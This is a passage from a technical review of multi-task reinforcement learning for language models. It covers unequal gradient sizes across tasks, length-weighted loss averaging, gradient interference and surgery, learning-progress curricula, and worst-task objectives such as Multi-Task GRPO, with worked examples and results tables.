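Training on other prompts can make a model worse at prompts it has mastered, whose own groups provide no training signal while every rollout is right. Liao and colleagues took prompts on which all 16 rollouts were right and retested the model on them after the next training step. Its accuracy averaged about 95%. They attribute the drop to forgetting, but part of it is probably a selection effect. A model with a 95% chance of answering a prompt correctly will get all 16 rollouts right about 44% of the time, so retesting would show some failures even if the model hadn't changed.

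Liao and colleagues found stronger evidence of forgetting when they tried to prevent it. They kept the mastered prompts in the batch and penalized updates that changed the model's answers to them by more than a small amount. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 44.2% without changing the weights of other prompts.

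## Do some tasks dominate even when all are sampled equally?

The three-task example assumed that the contrast between right and wrong answers is equally large in every task. The gradients Wu and colleagues measured under equal sampling suggest that it can differ greatly between tasks.

### Gradients of very different sizes

Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B. One training mixture covered contest programming (Code), combining given numbers to reach a target (Countdown), mathematics problems (MATH) and questions about financial tables and text (FinQA). The other covered basic arithmetic, MATH and a harder mathematics set called DeepScaleR. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in the required format earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0.

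Random noise in every parameter makes the gradient from a single batch look larger than the true gradient. The researchers split each batch in two and took the dot product of the two halves' gradients, so that the noise cancels out on average. To save computation, they measured gradients only in the model's last attention block. In a check on the 3B Qwen model, the same tasks also had the largest gradients in the first and middle blocks.

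In Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient for Code was up to 15 times that for MATH, so the gradient itself was up to 3.9 times as large. In the mathematics mixture, the squared gradient for Arithmetic was up to 33 times those of the other tasks, so its gradient was up to 5.7 times as large. If the other two mathematics tasks had gradients of the same size as each other at that peak, Arithmetic would supply about 74% of the update from a third of the prompts.

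Wu and colleagues tested whether the tasks with large gradients also improved the most, which might make their dominance desirable. They compared the average training reward shortly before and after several points in training. Code had the largest gradients in its mixture but one of the smallest gains. Arithmetic improved mostly at the start. In the second half of training, it gained the least but still had the largest gradients.

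Wu and colleagues offer a partial explanation from the theory of convex functions. Within one task, the squared gradient tends to shrink with the room for improvement, but the ratio between them depends on how sharply the loss curves. If a task's loss is ½βx², where x is the distance from the best setting, its squared gradient is 2β times the room for improvement. A task with 33 times the β therefore has 33 times the squared gradient for the same room for improvement. A language model's loss isn't convex, so this shows only one way the mismatch could have arisen.

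None of the simpler explanations they checked worked:

- **Advantage:** at the same average size of advantage, FinQA produced much larger gradients than MATH.
- **Reward:** gradients shrank within each task as reward rose, but tasks with higher rewards didn't consistently have smaller or larger gradients.
- **Length:** FinQA had large gradients and long prompts, averaging 1,162 tokens, but Arithmetic had the largest gradients in its mixture and the shortest prompts, at 105 tokens. Response length didn't explain the differences either.

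### Sampling by gradient size

In a second test, Wu and colleagues drew more prompts from tasks with larger gradients, while keeping each task's share at 10% or more. If a large gradient meant that the model had more to learn from a task, this should have raised average accuracy.

| Model | Four domains, equal sampling | Four domains, by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient |
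|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.37 | 50.46 | 63.33 | 64.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.62 | 46.12 | 55.60 | 55.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.97 | 60.48 | 69.67 | 66.00 |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. The largest drop was in mathematics for Qwen2.5-7B, where extra practice on Arithmetic raised accuracy on that task from 99.2% to 99.6%, while accuracy on DeepScaleR fell from 41.4% to 34.2%.

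Most of the other differences could be due to chance. In another run, the researchers used a setting that left the sampling almost equal, yet Llama's four-domain average fell 2.93 points, from 46.62 to 43.69. Only the 3.67-point drop for Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics is larger.

This test also made the imbalance worse. Wu and colleagues didn't equalise the gradients and measure whether the other tasks improved, so the study can't show how much the imbalance harms those tasks.

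How much a task with larger gradients dominates also depends on the optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes. Developers usually train language models with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which divides each parameter's change by the recent size of its gradients. Suppose Arithmetic produces gradients of 5.7 on one set of parameters, and MATH produces gradients of 1 on a different set. Plain gradient steps would move the first set 5.7 times as far, but Adam would move both sets about equally. If the two tasks instead push the same parameter in opposite directions, the net gradient is 4.7 in Arithmetic's direction, and rescaling it doesn't change that direction.

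Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a correction in *GoLongRL*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on nine long-document tasks with reward formulas that vary by different amounts. They divided each advantage by a typical standard deviation for the whole task instead of the standard deviation of its own group. The spread in average advantage between tasks, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, fell from 0.34 to 0.18.

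The full method, which also adjusts for difficulty, raised the average on six benchmarks from 62.2 to 63.0, but two other settings of the difficulty adjustment gave 61.3 and 61.5, below ordinary GRPO. Tasks with equal advantages can also still have unequal gradients, as with FinQA and MATH.

### Long answers and short answers

In a mixed batch, a task with long answers can get much more weight, depending on how the program averages the loss. Wu and colleagues expected length not to matter because the loss is an average over tokens, but that is true only if the program averages each task separately.

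GRPO originally averaged the loss over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so every answer counted equally. *DAPO* averages over all the tokens at once, so an answer's weight is proportional to its length. If a batch contains a mathematics answer of 10,000 tokens and an instruction-following answer of 400, the short answer gets half the weight under GRPO's original method and 3.8% under *DAPO*'s. Dr. GRPO divides the total loss by a fixed number of tokens. The formulas in *VL Norm* (2025) show that this gives answers the same relative weights as *DAPO*'s method, but the whole update grows when answers get longer.

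*DAPO* switched from equal weight per answer to equal weight per token because each token in a long answer had little influence, so training did too little to discourage bad patterns there. It reports that answers became unhealthily long as a result. *What Broke & Why* instead attributes long answers to equal weight per token, which it argues rewards length regardless of correctness.

The effect probably depends on which answers are longer. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that equal weight per token changes the balance between right and wrong answers when their average lengths differ. If half the answers in a group are wrong, and the wrong answers are twice as long as the right ones, the wrong answers get twice as much total weight.

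Whether this affects the balance between tasks depends on which answers the program averages together. *DAPO*'s formula averages over the answers to one prompt, which gives every prompt the same weight. *VL Norm* describes the method as an average over the whole batch, which favours tasks with long answers.

Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Open-MOPD*, where they trained a 3-billion-parameter student model to imitate three specialised teachers. The student writes an answer, and the teacher for that task supplies a training signal for every token. Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 for mathematics and code. Giving it a third of the tokens through sampling alone would have required about 34 times as many instruction-following prompts.

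When the loss was instead reweighted so that each task had a third of the total token weight, the instruction-following score rose from 43.64 to 47.53, closing 63% of the gap to a student trained only on that task. The code score rose by 0.3 points and the mathematics score fell by 0.7. This is better evidence that correcting an imbalance can help, although the training signal came from teachers rather than rewards.

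Other developers also correct for length. *RM-OPD* (2026) gives each domain's average loss a fixed weight. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) averages within each answer, then within each domain, then across domains. Both corrections stop long answers from dominating, but neither removes the differences in gradient size that Wu and colleagues found.

### When one task harms another

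Even with balanced weights, an update that improves one task can make another worse, which researchers call interference. For a small step, the effect of one task's update on another depends on the dot product of their gradients. The update helps the other task if the dot product is positive and harms it if negative. A dot product of zero means the gradients are at right angles. Researchers usually report the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which doesn't depend on their size and ranges from −1 to 1.

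Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients are (5, 0) for task A and (−0.6, 0.8) for task B. Their sum is (4.4, 0.8). A small step in that direction makes task B worse, because its dot product with B's gradient is −2. Gradient surgery removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g_A′ = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) g_B, and likewise for g_B

The sum then becomes (3.2, 3.2), and its dot product with B's gradient is +0.64. Task B now improves, but task A improves more slowly because its dot product falls from 22 to 16.

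Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, found that gradients from mathematics and general chat frequently conflict. Qwen2.5-7B did worse when trained on a mixture than the best models trained on one domain, and it stayed behind the mathematics-only model even when 90% of the mixture was mathematics. When the model trained on one domain after the other, learning mathematics first left it 9.6 points below a chat-only model on chat, while learning chat first lowered its mathematics score by only 1.3 points. A likely reason is that training on mathematics makes the model's choice of tokens less varied, so it can explore less when it moves on to chat.

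*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference when a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use together. The mixed model scored 81.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.7% for a model trained only on mathematics, but on coding it scored about two points below a model trained only on coding. With a similar computing budget, mixed training scored an average of 4.15 points higher than training separate models and merging them. Most of these domains reward careful reasoning, whereas Cai and colleagues combined mathematics with chat scored by a model of human preferences. Interference may therefore depend more on which tasks a developer mixes than on how many.

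Gao and colleagues also found little sign of conflict. Their teachers disagreed strongly on only 0.62% of tokens, and removing the most disputed tokens from the loss lowered the student's score.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, compared the total parameter changes from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different tasks. The changes from reinforcement learning were almost orthogonal, with cosines of about 0.00001, while those from training on example answers overlapped much more. Reinforcement learning on one task also raised accuracy on the others by an average of 2.3 points. But training on a mixture of tasks improved accuracy by 12.6% on average, while training on one task after another improved it by 24.9%. Zhu and colleagues suggest unequal gradients as one possible reason.

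Training on one task can still harm another when their gradients are orthogonal. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.49 to 59.90 after question answering and to 57.66 after creative writing. Yet in a separate run that mixed the domains, the cosine between the full gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed near zero. The gradients consistently conflicted in some parts of the model and agreed in others, and these effects cancelled out in the total.

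Curvature is another reason why the cosine can miss harm. If later training moves the parameters by δ, the change in the mathematics loss is approximately:

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the mathematics loss, and H describes its curvature. After successful training on mathematics, g is close to zero, so the first term is small whatever the direction of δ. The second term can still be large if the loss rises steeply in the direction of δ. In this case, the damage was easy to repair, since a short return to training on mathematics raised the score to 66.04.

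In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of predicting such damage in repeated training runs. The cosine between gradients at the same step had a correlation of only −0.19 with later damage. A better predictor was how far one update raised the probability of tokens that the previous update had lowered, with a correlation of 0.40. But that estimate comes from 16 runs and has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.05 to 0.69.

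### Is a weighted sum enough?

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to adding up the tasks' gradients, but two studies from 2022 questioned whether they help. In one of them, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) found that adding the losses matched or beat more complex methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning, as long as training also used standard techniques for stabilising it and preventing overfitting. The researchers suggest that the complex methods may work partly because they also prevent overfitting.

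In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran large experiments on language and vision tasks. They found that multi-task optimization methods gave no improvement beyond what a weighted average of the losses could achieve. Neither study covered reinforcement learning of large language models.

Cai and colleagues' results support using gradient surgery for these models. They applied it both to the whole gradient and separately within each module, such as an attention layer. The table shows average scores after training on mathematics and chat.

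| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 40.4 | 25.9 |
| Surgery on the whole gradient | 44.2 | 30.1 |
| Surgery within each module | 44.9 | 30.2 |

Much of Qwen's improvement comes from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, where surgery within modules raised the score from 26.2 to 59.3. Its mathematics average rose only from 58.9 to 60.0. The plain mixture used equal parts of mathematics and chat, with most training settings taken from earlier work, so the comparison doesn't show that surgery would beat the carefully weighted sum that Xin and colleagues defended.

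Lin and colleagues report a further gain of 5.7% over surgery within modules on a 30-billion-parameter model. Their method gives one domain extra weight at each step and discourages updates that reverse the previous one. Giving all domains equal weight cut the average score by 51.4%, and applying the corrections to tokens at random cut it by 50.8%. Such large drops suggest that training broke down in those runs, so they are weak evidence of how much each part of the method contributes.

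Gradient surgery also can't correct an imbalance between orthogonal gradients, because neither gradient has an opposing part to remove. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) makes this point about a model that both interprets and generates images. In that model, surgery gave nearly the same update as plain addition, and the larger gradient still dominated.

A weighted sum can correct a difference in gradient size. If Arithmetic's gradient is 5.7 times as large as the others, dividing its weight by 5.7 makes the contributions equal. Wu and colleagues' findings therefore give a reason to doubt equal weights, but not weighted sums in general.

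However, the weights needed to give tasks equal shares of the update can change quickly during training. Gao and colleagues fixed each task's share of the token weight at a third, but instruction following's estimated share of the update fell from 48.7% to about 9% within 25 steps, as the differences between student and teacher shrank faster on some tasks than on others.

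## Do curricula that follow learning progress help neglected tasks?

Fixed weights can't keep each task's share of the update constant if those shares shift within a few dozen steps. A curriculum is a rule for changing which tasks the training program samples during training. Some curricula follow a schedule, such as easy problems before hard ones. Many recent ones monitor the run and more often sample the tasks the model currently seems to be learning from.

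### How the program picks tasks

Most of these curricula treat the choice of task as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find out which slot machines pay best while playing them. Each task is a machine, and its payout is a signal of how useful the latest training on that task was. Because payouts change as the model learns, the program keeps a running score Q for each task:

new Q = α × latest signal + (1 − α) × old Q

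The parameter α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value gives recent results more weight. The program then picks task c with probability proportional to e^(Q_c/τ). When the temperature τ is low, it concentrates on the tasks with the highest scores, and when τ is high, it samples almost evenly.

*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the average absolute advantage as its signal of learning progress. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, this equals 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. It peaks at a pass rate of one half, as does the size of GRPO's update. A task with a 5% pass rate therefore gets the same score as one with a 95% pass rate.

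In the earlier three-task example, with groups of eight, the signals would be 0.93 for coding, 0.23 for olympiad mathematics and 0.10 for instruction following. At a temperature of 1, the program would draw 52% of prompts from coding, 26% from olympiad mathematics and 23% from instruction following. Coding's share of the update would rise from 73% under equal sampling to 85%, because the curriculum draws more prompts from the task whose updates are already largest.

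*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) selects individual questions by the variance of their outcomes, p(1 − p), where p is the model's pass rate on the question. Before each update, the model typically attempts every question in a candidate pool eight times, then trains on the quarter with the highest variance. With equal numbers of candidates from the three tasks, coding would fill about 98% of the batch. Once the model had mastered coding, with a pass rate of 0.98, more than half of the candidates with both passes and failures would come from olympiad mathematics.

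### What following advantage or variance achieves

Chen and colleagues first trained on one kind of problem at a time, treating each difficulty level as a separate task. They used Countdown, Zebra puzzles (working out who owns what from a list of clues), ARC-1D (finding patterns), and mathematics. On Countdown, Zebra and ARC-1D puzzles harder than any in training, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 6 to 7 points higher with the curriculum than with random sampling. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points on Zebra but lost 1.1 on Countdown and 1.8 on ARC-1D.

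They then trained the smaller model on all three kinds of puzzle together. On the harder puzzles, its accuracy rose from 41.8% to 42.8% on Countdown, from 25.4% to 31.2% on Zebra and from 25.1% to 32.7% on ARC-1D. The two weaker tasks gained most. However, when Yu and colleagues repeated this comparison with three training runs per method, the average rose only from 25.5% to 26.7%. One difference is that Chen and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint, while Yu and colleagues report scores at the end of training.

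Foster and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics. It raised final accuracy by 2.1 to 2.7 points in four comparisons that used Proximal Policy Optimization or its variant VinePPO. With GRPO, the average over five benchmarks rose from 35.5% to 37.1%, and accuracy improved on every benchmark except AIME, where it stayed close to the baseline. Foster and colleagues also point out that high variance doesn't always mean there is something to learn. A model asked to guess the result of a coin flip will be right half the time, which gives the highest possible variance, but practice won't help.

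### Following progress

A large advantage shows that some rollouts scored better than others, but not that the model is improving. *PAC*, Yu and colleagues' curriculum, therefore multiplies the average absolute advantage by a progress term:

signal = (1 + progress) × average absolute advantage

The program calculates progress by fitting a straight line to the task's average reward over the last 16 steps. It then divides the line's slope by the sum of the absolute values of all tasks' slopes, so progress lies between −1 and 1. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) uses progress alone, measured as current validation accuracy minus the recent average accuracy.

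Because progress can be negative, PAC can reduce practice on a task that the model is forgetting. Suppose a model's pass rate on instruction following falls from 98% to 90%. With groups of eight, the average absolute advantage rises from 0.10 to 0.42, so a curriculum based on advantage would give the task more practice. If the falling reward made progress −0.5, PAC would halve that signal. Using the absolute value of the slope would avoid this, but it would also give more practice to tasks whose scores merely fluctuate.

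Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and the others always tell the truth. PAC raised the average over the three domains from 43.5% with random sampling to 51.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the puzzles, which rose from 64.0% to 88.8%. Mathematics and code barely changed, going from 45.0% to 44.6% and from 21.7% to 21.8%. Self-Evolving Curriculum also raised the average, to 47.2%, but mathematics fell to 35.2%.

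It is less clear that the progress term caused PAC's better results. Yu and colleagues argue that this term moved practice away from the puzzles once their rewards stopped rising, but their measurements suggest that the other term did. The puzzles' share of sampling rose to about 60% and later fell to 25%. By the end, the puzzles' average advantage was 0.15, compared with 0.33 for mathematics and 0.30 for code, while their progress was still the highest of the three. When Yu and colleagues tested PAC without the progress term, the average score fell to 47.2%. But all five benchmark scores for that version are identical to those for Self-Evolving Curriculum, so the test adds no separate evidence.

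### Following benefit to other tasks

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, also ask whether practice on one domain helps the others. Their curriculum keeps a running average of each domain's gradient direction and calculates the mean cosine between that average and those of the other domains. It rescales these means so that the lowest is about 0 and the highest about 1. The rescaled score makes up 80% of the signal, and a normalised version of the average advantage makes up the other 20%.

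The new curriculum was tested on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on mathematics, code, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does), tables and science. Compared with random sampling, it raised the average score over the six domains by 2.1 points on both models, from 31.8% to 33.9% for Qwen and from 29.2% to 31.3% for Llama. Self-Evolving Curriculum beat random sampling by 0.3 points on Qwen and fell 0.7 points behind it on Llama. By about step 60, Self-Evolving Curriculum was drawing half its samples from science. The new curriculum reduced science's share after an early peak and moved practice towards tables.

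This signal favours tasks that resemble the rest of the mixture. The gradients for mathematics and code aligned poorly with those of other domains, so both were sampled less than under equal sampling. Both still improved slightly, perhaps because the models were already good at them from pre-training. A poorly learned task whose gradients also align poorly could do worse, since training on other tasks wouldn't help it and the curriculum would rarely sample it.

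### Average gains and the weakest task

Both studies report results for each task, so average gains can be compared with results on the task where the model scores lowest. Each cell in the table gives average accuracy followed by accuracy on that weakest task, both as percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Mixture and model | Random sampling | Self-Evolving Curriculum | Newer curriculum |
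|---|---|---|---|
| Three puzzles, 3B | 25.5 / 22.9 | 26.7 / 24.0 | 30.2 / 27.1 (PAC) |
| Three puzzles, 7B | 33.1 / 29.4 | 34.0 / 30.4 | 36.9 / 29.6 (PAC) |
| Mathematics, code, logic, 7B | 43.5 / 21.7 | 47.2 / 21.4 | 51.7 / 21.8 (PAC) |
| Mathematics, code, logic, 32B | 55.6 / 24.7 | 57.8 / 23.6 | 60.0 / 25.3 (PAC) |
| Six domains, Qwen3-1.7B | 31.8 / 13.0 | 32.1 / 13.6 | 33.9 / 18.1 (transfer) |
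| Six domains, Llama-3.2-3B | 29.2 / 15.7 | 28.5 / 18.3 | 31.3 / 18.5 (transfer) |

PAC raised the average by 3.8 to 8.2 points, but the weakest task improved clearly in only one of its four comparisons. With the transfer signal, the weakest domain, logic, gained more than the average on both models. Almost all of that gain came from Zebra puzzles. On the other logic benchmark, ARC-AGI, every method scored below 1.5%.

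The task with the lowest score isn't always the most neglected, because some benchmarks are harder than others. Yu and colleagues also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on each domain, which gives a rough estimate of the score possible if that domain got all the training. The model trained only on code scored just 25.0%, and random sampling came within 3.3 points of it. The gap was 6.5 points for mathematics and 29.1 for the puzzles.

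By this measure, PAC did help the most neglected task, the puzzles. It cut their shortfall to 4.3 points, leaving mathematics with the largest shortfall, at 6.8 points. Self-Evolving Curriculum cut the puzzles' shortfall to 8.0 points but increased the mathematics shortfall to 16.2. The puzzles were also the task on which the model could improve fastest, so a curriculum that follows learning progress would tend to favour them. It would not give the same preference to a neglected task that improves slowly.

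### Rare problems within a task

A task's average can also hide neglected kinds of problem. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) sorts about 17,000 mathematics problems into a tree of types, using the model's own internal representations. Its curriculum works down from the top of the tree to a single problem, choosing branches partly at random but favoring those where recent outcomes have varied most. The result on each problem also updates the estimates for the branches above it, which affects how often the curriculum picks related problems.

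They compared this with a version that used the same signal but ignored the tree. Both versions learned the training problems at a similar speed, and faster than uniform sampling, but the one without the tree spent more of its practice on common types of problem. *DAPO*'s dynamic sampling did poorly on Chinese mathematics benchmarks, which resemble only a small part of the training data. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this is partly because its code discards surplus prompts when a batch fills up.

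Covering more types of problem didn't improve every result. The tree-based curriculum did well on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but worse than some alternatives on several mathematics benchmarks. When McKenzie and colleagues steered sampling towards problems that resembled AIME 2024, results on similar competitions improved, although the average variance of outcomes stayed about the same. Developers can therefore use variance to find problems the model can learn from, but they still have to decide which kinds of problem matter.

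### Can a task wait its turn?

A task that the model never solves scores zero under the advantage and variance signals, so it gets less practice. The argument for this is that the model can't yet learn from practising such a task with GRPO, and that training on other tasks may enable the model to solve it later.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, provide the clearest evidence that adding easier problems can help a model learn ones it never solves. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded during training, so ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as did three methods designed to help when rewards are rare. When half the training problems were smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve about 85%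 of the large ones. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the large ones.

Only some easier problems helped. Mixing in graphs with only two branches, or with branches of only two nodes, didn't. The model learned to explore two branches and then answer when trained with the two-branch graphs, and to look the answer up directly when trained with the two-node branches. Neither strategy works on the large graph. Training on an equal mixture of all four sizes did work, so a developer may not need to know in advance which easier problems will help.

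*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains when this kind of progress is possible. It analyses a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that must apply a sequence of operations in the right order. If the training mixture contains sequences of gradually increasing length, learning one length makes the next one learnable while the shorter sequences still provide a signal. If the gaps between lengths are large, the model makes no progress for a long time and then improves suddenly. The paper's experiments on multiplication with different numbers of digits showed the same pattern, and some runs with large gaps never recovered.

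Both studies use easier versions of the same task. Evidence that training on a different task can make an unsolved one learnable is much weaker. Yang and colleagues found that training on tables alone raised accuracy on simulation by 14.6 points, but the model could already solve some simulation problems. They chose an instruction-tuned version of Llama because the base model produced no correct rollouts in several domains, so their results don't show whether transfer could have made those domains learnable for the base model.

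Giving a hard task more practice may not be enough either. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, models trained only on hard mathematics problems improved little on them. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), however, reports that problems labelled "unlearnable" in earlier work do improve, about a third as fast as learnable ones, and that the label depends heavily on how many rollouts researchers sample. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time, so eight failures can't show whether the problem is impossible or just very hard.

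A curriculum therefore has to keep sampling a task that seems hopeless, or it may not detect when the task becomes learnable. In Self-Evolving Curriculum, how often it samples such a task depends on the temperature. Suppose the model solves each of two tasks half the time and never solves a third. At a temperature of 1, the third task gets 17% of the prompts. At 0.2, it gets 0.5%, or about one prompt in a batch of 256.

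## What does it take to protect the weakest task?

A curriculum that follows learning progress helps a neglected task only if that task improves quickly. A developer can instead change the objective to maximise the lowest task reward rather than the average.

Protecting the weakest task can lower the average a lot. In the earlier example of a worker with two tasks, the average chance of success is highest, at 0.474, when 90% of the effort goes to the easier task, but the harder task then has only a 0.095 chance. The lower of the two chances is highest when 90% of the effort goes to the harder task instead. Both chances are then 0.285, which triples the harder task's chance but reduces the average to 0.285.

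### From the average to the worst case

The idea comes from distributionally robust optimisation. A developer who doesn't know what mixture of data a model will meet trains it to do as well as possible on the least favourable one. With expected rewards J₁ to J_K on K tasks, training looks for the model with the highest value of:

minimum over weights z of (z₁J₁ + … + z_KJ_K)

The task weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For any given model, the weighted average reward is lowest when all the weight is on the task with the lowest reward, and it then equals the reward on that task. If users bring an unknown mixture of the trained tasks, the model's average reward on their prompts can't be lower than its reward on that task.

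Ramesh and colleagues start from a softer requirement, which is to maximise the average while keeping the gap between any two tasks at or below a limit ε. They replace this limit with a penalty on weights that differ from 1/K:

minimum over weights z of (z₁J₁ + … + z_KJ_K + ½ε(|z₁ − 1/K| + … + |z_K − 1/K|))

Suppose the rewards on three tasks are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and ε is 0.4. The first task is 0.6 ahead of the worst, which is more than ε, so its third of the weight moves to the worst task. The second task is 0.3 ahead, so it keeps its weight. The weights are then 0, 1/3 and 2/3. With ε at 0, all the weight goes to the worst task, and with a large enough ε, the objective is the plain average.

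### Finding the task that is failing

Earlier methods of this kind alternate between updating the model and giving more weight to the groups of data with the highest loss. This works only if a high loss means poor performance, which isn't true of GRPO. Its loss can be zero both when every answer to a prompt is wrong and when every answer is right. GRPO subtracts the mean reward for the prompt from each answer's reward, so the advantages add up to zero. If each answer counts equally and there is no drift penalty, the loss is therefore zero before each update, whatever the pass rate.

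Ramesh and colleagues therefore base the weights on the rewards themselves. Their algorithm, Multi-Task GRPO, keeps a number ξ_k for each task and makes the task's weight z_k proportional to e^(ξ_k). After each update to the model, it changes these numbers:

new ξ_k = old ξ_k − β z_k (J_k − weighted average reward)

Here β sets the size of the step. If three tasks have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and start with equal weights, one step with β = 1 changes the weights to 30%, 33% and 37%.

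If the rewards stayed the same, repeated steps would move nearly all the weight to the third task. Something similar happened in training when Ramesh and colleagues set the weights using only the rewards. The weight of the current worst task quickly rose to almost 1 and stayed there until another task became the worst. After the early steps, the model got almost no practice on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle.

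To prevent this, they add a measure of improvement. The algorithm replaces J_k in the formula above with:

signal = I_k + λJ_k

I_k is the change in the task's GRPO objective caused by the latest update. This change shows whether the update helped, although the objective's value doesn't measure how well the model does on the task. A task gains weight when its signal is low, so training shifts towards tasks that have low rewards or have stopped improving. PAC, the curriculum from the previous section, instead gives more training to tasks that are improving.

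The setting λ determines how much low reward counts compared with slow improvement. Suppose one task has a reward of 0.9 and has stopped improving, while another has a reward of 0.3 and an improvement of 0.1. At λ = 0.25, their signals are 0.225 and 0.175, and the weaker task gains weight because its signal is lower. At λ = 0.1, the signals are 0.09 and 0.13, so the stronger task gains weight. A low λ can therefore give more practice to a task that has stopped improving because the model has mastered it.

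Ramesh and colleagues also tried pulling the weights back towards equality instead of measuring improvement. This prevented the collapse, but with nine tasks a strong pull left worst-task accuracy below that of ordinary training with DAPO.

### Restoring the intended shares

Higher weights don't help a task much if most of its groups give no training signal. Ramesh and colleagues tried changing the weights without changing the sampler. ARC, a set of puzzles about inferring a rule from examples, then had an average weight of about 80% but supplied only about 45% of the useful groups.

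The sampler fills each task's places separately. It uses the weights to decide how many useful groups each task should supply. It then draws extra prompts from tasks that have recently produced many silent groups, discards the silent ones, and draws again for any task that is still short. If places remain after a fixed number of rounds, it fills them with spare groups from other tasks.

In the earlier example with coding, olympiad mathematics and instruction following, getting 100 useful groups from each would take about 101, 297 and 670 prompts, or about 1,070 in total, compared with about 610 if the program refilled the batch from the equal mixture. The training shares would change from 73%, 19% and 8% to about 40%, 30% and 29%. They still wouldn't be equal, because lopsided groups produce smaller updates than evenly split ones.

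### Results on the worst task

The first experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, Zebra puzzles and ARC at medium difficulty. With λ = 0.25, Multi-Task GRPO reached a worst-task accuracy of 58.8%, which is 28 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Ramesh and colleagues also tested the two parts of the method separately:

| Method | Worst-task accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
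| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| GRPO with changing weights only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| New sampler with equal weights | 54.6% | 68.9% |

DAPO, which samples the tasks equally, accounts for 22 of the 28 points gained over GRPO, so most of the improvement doesn't come from favouring the worst task. The new sampler adds 2 points with equal weights, and changing the weights adds the last 4. Without the sampler, changing the weights raised worst-task accuracy but lowered the average by 8 points.

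With λ = 0.2, the method also reached a worst-task accuracy of 50% faster than DAPO, in 38.6 hours rather than 98, although each step took about 10% longer.

The second experiment used easy, medium and hard versions of the same three tasks. At λ = 1.2, worst-task accuracy was 46.3%, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Raising λ improved the worst task but lowered average accuracy. At low λ, the model beat DAPO's on hard tasks but did worse on easy ones. At high λ, the gains were mostly on the hard Zebra puzzles, where accuracy was lowest. Each version of a task had only 200 test questions, so a lead of 6 points is about 12 questions.

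In the third experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, ARC, and questions about chemistry and physics. ARC was the weakest task, with accuracy of 15.0% under GRPO, 25.0% under DAPO and 37.6% under Multi-Task GRPO at λ = 0.2. Multi-Task GRPO passed 25.0% after about 5.5 hours, while DAPO took 13.3 hours.

These models are small by current standards, and a program could check every answer. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how the method would work where rewards are less reliable, or on tasks outside the training mixture.

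### When the worst task can't improve

A strict worst-task objective can fail completely if one task is impossible. Suppose a task's reward stays at 0.1 however long the model trains. Every model that scores at least 0.1 on the other tasks then has the same worst-task reward, so the objective doesn't reward improvement on those tasks. In practice, Ramesh and colleagues' sampler would limit the damage. A task with no correct answers produces only silent groups, and the sampler eventually gives its places to other tasks, though only after using many rollouts on it.

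Bad grading is harder to guard against. If a grader rejects half of correct answers at random, a model that is always right averages a reward of 0.5. A coding task at 0.6 would look stronger, so the algorithm would move practice to the badly graded task. Nearly every group of eight answers on the badly graded task would contain both accepted and rejected ones, so the sampler would keep those groups in the batch even though the model had nothing left to learn from the task.

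The objective also treats equal rewards as equally good performance. In Yu and colleagues' curriculum experiments, it would have favoured code, where accuracy was lowest but already close to that of a model trained only on code. Accuracy on the puzzles was higher but had much more room to improve. Comparing accuracy on each task with that of a model trained only on that task would better show which task has the most room to improve, but it requires training a separate model for every task.

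### One task after another

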